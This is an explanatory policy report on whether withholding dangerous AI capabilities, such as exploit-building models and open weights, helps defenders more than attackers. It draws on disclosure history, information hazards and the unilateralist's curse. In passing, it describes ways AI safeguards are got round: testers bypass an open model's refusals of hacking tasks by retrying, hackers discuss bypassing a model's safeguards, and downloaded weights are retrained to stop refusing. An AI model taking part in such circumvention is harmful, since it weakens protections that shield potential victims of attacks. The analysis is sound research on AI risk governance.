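# Does withholding dangerous AI capabilities help attackers more than defenders?

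## What is withheld, and from whom

Some AI capabilities can be used both to cause harm and to prevent it. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. A model that answers hard questions about viruses helps vaccine researchers, but it could also help someone who wants to build a weapon. AI developers, governments and researchers therefore sometimes withhold a paper, a model, a tool or the details of a test from the public, either permanently or temporarily, or share it only with approved users. Critics object that the most capable attackers get the same capabilities in other ways, so withholding mostly deprives defenders.

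Whether the critics are right depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked what decides this balance for published AI research. Two of their factors matter for the rest of this report: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders could put adequate protection in place.

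### What a developer can hold back

If a laboratory finds that its newest model is good at breaking into computers, it has several decisions to make, and they need not all go the same way.

A laboratory can keep secret the fact that a capability exists. A rival who learns that something is possible knows that money spent on reproducing it will probably not be wasted. Or the laboratory can announce the capability and withhold the method, meaning the training recipe or attack technique. A published method helps a team with the skill and computing power to repeat the work, but is of little use to a person with neither. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced a capability and restricted the model that had it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how well Claude Mythos Preview could build attacks, and gave this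 as a main reason for releasing it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing.

Developers can also withhold a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download these numbers. Most leading models described as "open source" are only open-weight, because their makers withhold the training data and process. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its own GLM models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. The main drawback is loss of control, since a company can postpone releasing weights but can't undo the release. Without the developer's knowledge, anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful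 requests, then share the altered copy. Defenders also benefit from open weights, because they can run the model on their own machines, adapt it to their own systems and keep confidential material in-house.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send their requests over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. It can therefore open a hosted model to the public but block some uses of it. Under vetted access, a provider opens the restricted uses, or the whole model, to people it has checked. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that some developers already limit certain products for cybersecurity and biology to vetted organisations. In a staged release, a few users get the model first, and more people, or everyone, get it later.

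Two smaller things are also withheld. One is a particular software flaw, or a working method of attacking it, which becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix. The other is the detail of a dangerous-capability test, such as the questions a developer used to find out whether a model helps a novice through the steps of growing a pathogen. Publishing the test in full would also reveal which steps the model is good at. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, grants that withholding these details may reduce this risk, but notes that it also makes it hard for outsiders to check the test's quality or compare it with other tests. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers withhold their biological and chemical results entirely.

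### Attackers with other options, and attackers without

Withholding slows an attacker only if the attacker has no substitute, meaning another way to get the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the usual substitutes: building the capability independently, stealing it, getting it from a leak, training an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buying access through a middleman, or using an equivalent from a competitor or a foreign laboratory. Most of these take money, skill or patience. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, have enough of all three to try. Opportunistic attackers have little of any and act only when a capability is easy to obtain, so withholding it may be enough to stop them.

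Zhang describes a finer scale, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed to judge who could steal a model's weights. The lowest tier is amateurs. The second is a single person who knows information security and has a few weeks, their own equipment and up to $10,000. The third is criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth is the world's leading cyber institutions carrying out routine operations, and the fifth is those same institutions working on their highest priorities. The line between opportunistic and sophisticated attackers falls around the third tier.

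Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve leading developers and found that Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all, while others say only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The exception is Magic, a small coding-model company, whose policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Without that kind of detail, it is hard to assess an assurance that a model gives attackers no meaningful help, because the same model may be useless to a spy agency that already has better tools and greatly help a teenager.

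Not everyone who can download an open model can use it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced attackers. If that stayed true, it would weaken the case for withholding weights, since well-resourced attackers are the ones with substitutes for them. But it may well change, because developers also publish smaller versions that run on modest hardware.

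Defenders differ among themselves at least as much. A large software vendor has a security team, a budget and usually a channel for sending updates to its customers. Volunteer maintainers, often working in their spare time, look after code used in thousands of commercial products. Small organisations, such as clinics, schools and town water companies, mostly run software that other people wrote and wait for someone else to fix it. End users also wait, and may not know that a fix is needed. A vetted-access programme reaches the large vendors most easily, because they are few, known and able to sign contracts. Commey argues that large defenders cannot replace the scattered ones, because an extra maintainer covers code, languages and local set-ups that another copy of a central team's workflow would never reach.

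Access to a tool also doesn't guarantee that defenders can use it. Bengio and colleagues observe that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard method for assuring the tools' quality. Attackers can use a tool that fails nine times in ten because they can keep trying.

### From a flaw to a repaired system

Much of the evidence about these groups comes from software security, which has its own vocabulary. CERT, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for software flaws, defines an exploit as software that uses a flaw to achieve some effect. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, and an N-day as one that is public but repaired on only some devices. The patch gap is the time between the release of a repair (a patch) and its installation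 on the systems that need it.

An invented case shows how the terms relate. Two volunteers maintain a small component that opens invoice files. A company has built the component into a booking system that a clinic runs.

On 1 June a researcher discovers that a malformed invoice makes the component run any code it contains. The flaw is a zero-day until she writes to the volunteers that evening. They spend ten days on a repair and ten more testing it against other programs. They publish it on 21 June, and the flaw becomes an N-day. The commercial firm includes the repair in its own update on 5 July. The clinic's computer contractor, who visits once a month, installs the update on 20 July, so the clinic's patch gap is 29 days.

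A criminal gang learns of the flaw on 21 June, when it compares the old and new versions of the component and works out what the changes were for. By 25 June it has an exploit, which it can use against the clinic for 25 days. A foreign intelligence service had found the flaw on its own in May. The researcher's discretion during June therefore delayed the gang by three weeks but did not hinder the intelligence service. It also kept the clinic from learning that it should stop accepting invoices by e-mail. Had she published everything on 1 June (full disclosure), the clinic could have taken that precaution, but the gang could have started work before a repair existed. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainers first and publishing after a repair is available or a deadline has passed.

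*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds the same asymmetry into a formal game. The attacker must find the flaw, make an exploit and strike, but can skip the first step by working out the flaw from a published repair. The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. CERT draws a related distinction between a product and its instances. The volunteers repaired the product on 21 June, but the clinic's instance stayed unrepaired for another month.

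The gap between a fix being written and reaching users is often longer than people outside the field expect. For Firefox, a browser that updates itself, Xiao and colleagues measured a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users. Under Microsoft's managed update service for Windows, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of a fleet's enrolled devices, and those devices aren't forced to restart until day 11. Both are fast by industry standards, since industrial controllers and medical devices often wait for a fixed maintenance window.

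Zero-days are bought and sold. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a public patch existed, which is narrower than the definition Anthropic's researchers use. Among the zero-days it could attribute, commercial surveillance vendors, which supply spyware to paying customers, accounted for more than traditional state espionage groups for the first time. Financially motivated criminals accounted for nine. Historically, only the best-resourced groups held such exploits. Now that exploits can be bought, the difference between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers is partly a matter of money.

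### Less harm, or a better position

People who argue about withholding often confuse whether it reduces total harm with whether it improves defenders' position relative to the attackers they face. CERT rightly lists limiting attackers' advantage and reducing the impact of attacks as separate goals, because a policy can serve one at the expense of the other.

Suppose that a thousand small firms use the same software and that a state-backed group already has a model that finds flaws in it. A laboratory has built an equivalent model. If the laboratory withholds its model, the group breaks into 40 of the firms each year. If it publishes the model, the firms' suppliers use it to repair half the flaws the group relies on, and the group breaks into only 20. But publication also gives the model to opportunists who had nothing like it before, and each of them breaks into a firm, say, once in five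 years.

| | Break-ins by the state group | Break-ins by opportunists | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model withheld | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Model published, 50 opportunists | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model published, 200 opportunists | 20 | 40 | 60 |

In both publication cases, the defenders have caught up with the state group. If every break-in counts equally, publishing reduces total harm with 50 newcomers, leaves it unchanged with 100, and increases it by half with 200. But if a break-in by the state group does five times the damage of one by an opportunist, publishing does less harm even with 200 newcomers, causing 140 units of damage compared with 200 for withholding.

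The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If the laboratory shares the model with only a few large suppliers, they pull well ahead of the state group, but the group turns to firms that depend on volunteers' code and still manages 35 break-ins. That total is higher than the 30 that publication with 50 newcomers would have brought, even though the chosen defenders are better placed than ever.

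Commey argues that release can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while raising the total danger. Landolt and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides and not on the level they share. Their game has only one defender and one adversary. Because no newcomers can enter, improving the defender's position relative to the adversary is nearly the same as reducing harm. When newcomers can enter, the two effects need separate estimates. The usual measure of harm is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

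### Three positions and where to test them

Supporters of publishing argue that it helps defenders more, because capable attackers have substitutes for a withheld model and many defenders do not. Supporters of withholding argue that some harms are irreversible and no one can recall a published model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open release where it is safe, but insists that a developer hold back any model it cannot release safely. Landolt and colleagues defend a third position, giving defenders the capability first and everyone else later.

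Powerful AI models have a short record, so much of the evidence has to come from older fields in which people faced the same choice. Software security has decades of records of when people disclosed, fixed and exploited flaws, and defenders can usually fix a flaw once someone reveals it. With encryption, governments restricted the export of a mainly protective technology that foreigners could also build. Biology is the opposite case from software, because nobody can patch a human body and a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best.

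## The case for publishing: defenders gain more than attackers

Most of the people who argue for publishing dangerous AI capabilities work in computer security or build open models. At its strongest, their argument has five premises:

1. Capable attackers have substitutes, so withholding a capability takes little away from them.
2. Defenders outnumber attackers and control the systems under attack, so they can do more with the same tool.
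3. Outside scrutiny finds errors that insiders miss.
4. Secrecy removes the pressure on software makers to repair their products.
5. Restricted access concentrates power and revenue in a few firms, which then decide who may use the best tools.

Advocates of publishing conclude that it helps defenders more than attackers, and that anyone who wants to withhold a capability should have to show why that capability is an exception.

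### Ciphers and software flaws

The argument about secrecy goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for an army's cipher. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Only the key, which the correspondents can change, has to stay secret.

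He reasoned in part that if an army had to hide its code books and cipher machines, it could not give them to many officers, because it might lose a copy in any battle. Only commanders-in-chief could then write in cipher. If a design stayed secure after the enemy captured it, the army could give it to everyone who needed it.

In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) writes that any secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. Withholding model weights is hard to justify by that standard, because one theft ends the secrecy and a laboratory can't change stolen weights the way an army changes a compromised key.

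The principle tells designers not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't tell them to publish, as Schneier (2002) pointed out in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Publishing also helped cryptography because many experts were willing to check the designs and many people on the same side needed to build similar systems. Outsiders had found flaws in every cipher Schneier could think of that was developed in secret and later disclosed. He thought governments should still keep missile-guidance algorithms secret, because enemies could use them and few friendly builders could.

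An AI model that finds software flaws does better on his test, since thousands of friendly programmers could use it. But unlike a cipher, it can also be used against other people's defences. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a bank shouldn't count on attackers lacking such a model, but not that a laboratory should give it to them. Secrecy also has some value while it lasts. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, notes that secrecy increases the work an attacker must do.

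The argument about repair comes from the full-disclosure movement. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, Schneier (2001) described how researchers once reported flaws privately and CERT published them only after the maker had a fix. Makers therefore had no deadline. Some threatened the researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years, until researchers began to publish full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier later explained that a flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the maker, so the maker treats it as a public-relations problem and acts when the publicity is bad enough.

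He added that the threat of publication works almost as well as publication. This supports private reporting with a firm deadline at least as well as it supports immediate publication.

In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, objected to sharing details of security flaws only within a closed group. He gave the example of a worm that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server although no details of the flaw were public. The attacker had not needed them, but few makers of scanning tools had updated their products to detect the flaw. Levy expected any large closed group to leak and to exclude open-source developers, whose updates reveal what they fix. Both objections apply today to giving only vetted users access to dangerous AI capabilities.

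### Saxe and Z.ai

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models. Security leaders including Alex Stamos argued in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* that the models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders.

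Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in cybersecurity, made the broader case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026). He argues that because both sides can use the same models, the outcome depends on who adopts them, how and how fast. He thinks defenders have the advantage because there are far more of them, they have far more computing power, and they can check software with AI before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers have less to gain because they can already break into any organisation they choose. As evidence, he notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years and have not transformed attacks.

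Saxe argues that providers should offer strong cyber capabilities widely through hosted models, while watching for abuse. Attackers will mostly avoid a service that monitors and blocks them. They can instead use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind and which they can retrain for attack.

His argument for open weights is different. He concedes that stronger American open models would give attackers more capability that they could use unobserved. He would release them anyway, because he thinks it more dangerous for democracies to run their infrastructure on models that China indirectly controls. Someone who rejects that judgement can accept his argument about hosted models and still want weights withheld.

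Saxe is less convincing on how much defenders gain. His earlier essay, *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, describes security teams with no time for anything beyond the most obvious risks. If attackers don't need to find more flaws because they can already get in, neither do these teams, because they can't fix the flaws they already know about and need help with repairs. Saxe hopes that AI agents will provide that help but admits that this will take an enormous amount of innovation. He also says he would support locking down a model if the evidence favored it.

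Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model providers should not control them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that Z.ai offered to scan open-source maintainers' code for flaws, which could help volunteers with no security budget a great deal.

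But they could benefit without open weights, because Z.ai can run the scans on its own computers. Despite its slogans about openness, the company was also cautious. It delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to do safety work, gave selected partners access first, and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

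### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the argument about substitutes into a method for estimating marginal risk. An assessor works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
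4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded only that these studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the dangers were imaginary.

They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, because attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and defenders had better access to their own systems. They judged the risk from faked sexual images of real people to be much higher, because users could retrain open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and the victims had no good defence. The method can therefore count against publication.

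The low estimate for flaw-finding dates from February 2024. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. Those assumptions need rechecking. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected, and reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's scores at building exploits.

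The result also depends on the baseline. A new open model may let attackers do almost nothing they couldn't do with last month's open rival, but a good deal they couldn't do with closed models alone. Always using the latest open release as the baseline would hide the cumulative risk that Bengio and colleagues warned of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of publishing or the downsides of withholding.

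### Power and revenue

The developer of a closed model alone decides what users may do with it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread this power, because others can change the model's behaviour. They also warn that if most products depend on one model, a single fault can affect all of them.

Vetted access raises the same concern about who gets to defend themselves. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, notes that Project Glasswing grew from 50 organisations to 200 but heavily favoured large, well-known companies. OpenAI chose many of the same organisations for early access to its own cyber model. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier gives the example of Hugging Face, an AI company that had to use a Chinese model when it was attacked.

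Safety and commercial interest can be hard to separate. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes a safeguard in Fable 5 against distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Blocking distillation could deny attackers a substitute for Fable 5, but it could also protect Anthropic from a cheaper competitor. At first, when Anthropic suspected users of distillation, it switched them to a weaker model without telling them. After researchers objected, it apologised and made the switch visible.

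Publishers have interests too. Schneier warned in 2001 that people who publicise flaws often sell security services, though he added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad. Likewise, a company can profit from a restriction that also protects people. Withholding concentrates power whether or not it prevents attacks. That drawback can decide a close case, but it isn't evidence that defenders gain more from publication. The Stimson Center, which opposes lasting restrictions, accepts that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos.

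### From some attackers to all of them

Defenders can gain more than attackers even when every attacker gains something, so the conclusion doesn't strictly need the premise about substitutes. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, give the example of fuzzers, which anyone could download and which found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and could use them on systems that attackers could not inspect as closely.

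This conclusion depends on defenders being able to turn a tool into repairs. The R Street Institute imagines a bank and an attacker with the same model, and the bank wins because it can scan its own source code. But a clinic usually can't scan its booking system this way, because it doesn't have the source code. With open-source software, attackers can read the code too, so defenders' only advantage is that a repair is permanent on the machines where someone installs it.

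Outside scrutiny and pressure on software makers to fix flaws are better reasons for publishing research and flaws than for publishing model weights. Researchers need weights to study some faults in a model, but releasing weights doesn't give any particular software maker a deadline for fixing its software.

The argument is weakest where it infers that release adds little because some attackers already have the capability. This follows only if the attackers without a substitute are few or would do little damage, and if the substitute is as good as the withheld model for the attacker's task.

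Substitutes are often worse than they first appear. Aisle, a security start-up, found that all eight models it tested could detect a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). But according to the R Street Institute, Aisle ran the models on the relevant code, so they did not have to work out where to look. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5 at finding flaws, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8, but scored only 54.4 per cent against 78.0 on a test of building exploits. An attacker who had GLM-5.3 would therefore still have gained from getting Mythos 5.

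### Attackers with little skill

Opportunistic attackers are the main difficulty for this position, and some of its best-known supporters have said so. Schneier wrote in 2001 that once someone has turned a flaw into an automatic tool, anyone can use it, whatever their skill. He called distributing easy-to-use exploits irresponsible. Levy (2001), in a message to Bugtraq titled *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, accepted that in the short term detailed disclosure hurts people who don't keep up with security, but hoped that it would help them later.

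AI models can remove the need for skill in the same way. Schneier observed in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* that experienced developers had been able to get similar results since 2025 by building sophisticated software around weaker models. Fable made those results easy for anyone to get, so people without that skill gained the most from its release. Some signs suggest that attackers want such help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, though these discussions don't show how many of them broke into anything.

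Supporters of publishing can say that providers of hosted models will detect abuse and close accounts, but providers can't do this once people can download the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that open models are at most a few months behind (the researcher Nathan Lambert estimates six to nine), so opportunists will soon have the capability anyway. They would rather spend money on protecting schools, hospitals and small businesses than on enforcing restrictions. But they note that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites when internet worms were new, and they accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. A delay of a few months is then worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their systems.

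Saxe would concentrate on the neglected basics that let attackers into most networks, such as exposed administration pages, logins without two-factor authentication and old software with known flaws. Fixing these would stop many opportunists, whichever model they had. But the organisations that leave them unfixed often have nobody to do the work, and a published model doesn't help them until someone builds it into a service they can use.

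## The case for withholding: some harms cannot be repaired or recalled

Someone who favours withholding can accept that a published model would help the average defender more than the average attacker. They worry about the worst outcomes, and about the many people who might want to cause one but currently don't know how.

Defenders have to stop every attempt, because attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. Suppose a city's defences stop 99 per cent of serious attacks. If ten people attack independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If an easily obtained tool raises the number of attackers to a hundred, the chance rises to 63 per cent. To bring it back to 10 per cent, the city would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attacks. The same tool would therefore have to cut the city's failure rate to a tenth of what it was just to keep the risk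 from rising.

Whether the city can recover from a failure depends on the harm. After a break-in to its payroll system, it can restore the data and repair the flaw, but it can't undo an epidemic. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) therefore suggest in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the bar for publishing should be higher for a finding that could, at worst, threaten civilisation than for one that could, at worst, give terrorists a new weapon.

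### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger and classified its types. An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Several of his types match things a laboratory can withhold. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Model weights are an unusually complete example, because anyone who downloads them has a working system, not just instructions for building one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and the mere news that a capability exists can be one.

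An attention hazard comes from pointing out facts that are already public. An attacker could do harm in many ways and has to work out which are promising. A defender who publishes a list of the worst weaknesses saves the attacker that work, and a laboratory that publishes its dangerous-capability tests in full might do the same.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, copied methods from *Science* and other journals, according to the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing anthrax, but never managed a large-scale release. Published articles were enough to start the programme but not to finish it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues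 consider information most dangerous when it supplies the hardest missing piece or makes up for a resource that attackers lack. An AI model that could replace an experienced microbiologist might do both.

Bostrom also distinguishes an enemy hazard, in which a particular opponent becomes stronger by learning something, from a development hazard, in which progress creates abilities that many people could abuse. He warns that if secrets leak faster as a lead grows, a leader who keeps racing may only speed up both sides. By this reasoning, a laboratory that builds a dangerous model and never releases it has still made something worth stealing. One response he suggests is to invest less in making such discoveries.

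Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because information brings such large benefits, and he doesn't conclude that secrecy is generally wise. He also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of reporting the truth.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find ways round them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, "these options are lost permanently". An open model's safeguards may also be weak before anyone removes them. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking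 tasks, the testers got round the refusals by retrying a few times.

AISI counts permanence among the benefits too, since honest users get a model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

Websites can remove a model they host. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but motivated misusers can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release can make other companies' models less safe.

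Economists have a general argument for caution about decisions like this, based on quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher and, separately, Henry introduced the concept in 1974, and the OECD explains it in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that releasing a model's weights would do 100 units of good and a 20 per cent chance that it would do 300 units of harm. Releasing now has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20, so it looks worthwhile. Now suppose the laboratory will know in six months which case it is in, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. If it waits, it will release only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 60 and reduces the expected benefit by only 8. If the laboratory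 could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble, it would have much less reason to wait.

This argument is weaker when developers have to release a model to learn about its risks. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided. Some information about AI does arrive that way, such as whether software makers have repaired known flaws. But developers learn how people misuse a model largely by letting people use it. A laboratory that keeps a model secret and learns nothing gives up the benefits of earlier release and gains little in return. If it hosts the model, it can learn from use and still withdraw access. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to prefer hosting to open weights than to prefer secrecy to hosting.

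### The most optimistic laboratory decides

A laboratory that waits may find that another has released an equivalent model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone. They assumed that every party wants what is best for everyone but sometimes misjudges whether the step would do good. If each acts on its own judgement, the step happens as soon as one party thinks it worthwhile. The most optimistic party in effect decides for all, and the more parties there are, the more it is likely to overestimate the step's value.

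Suppose that ten laboratories have equivalent models and that releasing the weights would in fact do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges independently and has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly concluding that release is safe. All ten judge correctly with a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. With *N* laboratories and an error probability of *p*, the chance of at least one release is

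1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

| Laboratories able to release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Each of the ten laboratories would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 1 per cent to bring their combined risk back to 10 per cent. These figures apply only if the errors are independent. If all ten laboratories relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 10 per cent.

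Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can share their evidence, though that may itself spread the dangerous information. Each party can also require a margin of safety before acting. In one model with four parties, each should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by at least the typical error in such estimates. Or the parties can vote. In the example above, a majority would approve the release only if at least six of the ten laboratories were wrong, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases.

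The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a beneficial release needed the consent of all ten laboratories, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 65 per cent of the time. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to decide jointly, but not to let the most cautious laboratory decide for everyone.

Physicists faced this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would use uranium fission to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the plan that Szilard and his friends proposed. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Enrico Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority. Frédéric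 Joliot's group in Paris had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs, and Joliot refused to join.

His group expected a bomb to be many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare uranium-235 to make one. But the French physicists also worried about losing funding and about others publishing first, and they doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. Bostrom and colleagues leave such motives out of their model, so it probably understates the problem among companies that compete for customers.

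Withholding worked better a year later. American journals began sending papers they were unsure about publishing to a voluntary committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, credits the committee with great success in preventing publication. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon could slow the neutrons in a reactor and did not publish the result. German physicists, relying on their own measurement, gave up on graphite, a cheap form of carbon that would have worked. Keeping the carbon result secret was useful even though the discovery of fission was already public.

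People do seem prone to the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants usually imposed risky events on others too often, acting when their own information slightly favoured it even though others might know more. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, reluctance to take sole blame made them more careful. That reluctance might restrain the few laboratories with the most advanced models, but is less likely to restrain the many people who can alter an open model and share it.

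Critics think Bostrom and colleagues overstate the problem. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that parties who know their own fallibility will already act more cautiously. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on the original paper's concession that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would probably have objected, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Ellsberg's leak also differs from the release of a dangerous AI capability, because he told the public what its government knew about a war and did not give anyone a new means of attack.

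### Complacency, substitutes and lost defences

Secrecy can make those who rely on it complacent and shield them from criticism. Bostrom himself writes that "secrecy breeds corruption", and cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so tend to see publication as a threat. Trying to suppress a secret can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

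These points count heavily against a laboratory that hides a model, its test results and its reasons from everyone, but much less against one that warns defenders what is coming and lets outsiders check its decision. In RAND's framework for biosecurity research, which works in roughly this way, researchers score each project by the probability and impact of misuse, and an independent body reviews their judgement. Most projects should pass quickly, but researchers on high-risk projects may have to leave sensitive methods or data out of what they publish.

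Another objection is that the capability will spread anyway. Niels Bohr raised it in 1939, when he doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts. He was probably right about experts, and supporters of withholding should not promise that it will stop governments for good. But Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out that when attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easily rediscovered fact can be risky, because many of those attackers would never have found it themselves.

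A short delay can then prevent harm even if defenders do nothing with it. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, 200 opportunists each broke into a firm once in five years. Keeping the model from them for six months prevents 20 break-ins. It also lets the state-backed group carry out 10 more than it could have against better-defended firms, so the delay prevents 10 on balance. With only 50 opportunists, the delay would do more harm than good. It prevents more break-ins if defenders repair their systems in the meantime. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, and estimates it at four to seven months for hacking skills. This argument supports a temporary restriction aimed at opportunists, because withholding the original model protects almost nobody once anyone can download an equally good one.

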